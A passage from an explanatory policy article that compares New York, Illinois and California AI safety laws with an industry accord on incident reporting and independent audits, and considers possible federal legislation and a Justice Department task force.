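| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Publishing safety protocols and sharing information about incidents | Incident reports within 72 hours; fines that rise for repeat violations |
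| Illinois's law | Outside assessment of a company's safety measures | Safety audits every year |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405, signed in autumn 2026 | Companies' own choice of auditors | A process for validating AI auditors |

California's 2025 law and the RAISE Act mostly deal with disclosure, but a company that ignores its own safety document can now face a penalty. The deadline for incident reports replaces the 2023 promise to share safety information, which companies could keep by joining a forum.

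These laws cover fewer incidents than the Super Intelligence Force's October announcement, which covers every incident but states no penalty. The laws are aimed at severe harm, so a false tip to the police would probably not count. Philadelphia's police would therefore have been entitled to quick notice only under the Force's demand, and it is not clear that anyone can enforce it.

Illinois goes further than the accord by requiring an audit every year. The accord's signatories chose to have auditors and could in principle stop, but a company bound by the Illinois requirement cannot skip a year in which it expects a bad result. Readers could also compare audits from year to year if the auditors used the same method and the results became public.

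California's two newer laws address who counts as a competent and independent auditor, which the accord leaves each company to decide. Crowell & Moring notes the resemblance between the accord's external auditor and these laws. Together, the Illinois and California approaches supply two of the prerequisites listed as missing in the critique of OpenAI's blueprint, a regular duty to be audited and a way to tell good auditors from bad ones. They still need a standard for how much testing is enough. If the six signatories finish their own standard first, state officials and auditors may well borrow it, and the companies would then have written much of a binding rule.

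Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which could change these arrangements. The bill shares several ideas with the accord and the state laws, including internal risk management and independent evaluation. A national policy framework from the White House (2026) was still only a proposal in July.

The Justice Department may also act against state laws. In November it announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate its cases involving AI. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* reports that it will absorb the work of an earlier body, which the attorney general announced in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the department's memorandum, the task force will also advise on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation".

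A federal law could extend annual audits to developers in every state, or it could override Illinois's requirement with something closer to the accord. Companies that ask for "national rules" could mean either, and asking whether they would accept a federal law that leaves stricter state laws in force would help clarify which.
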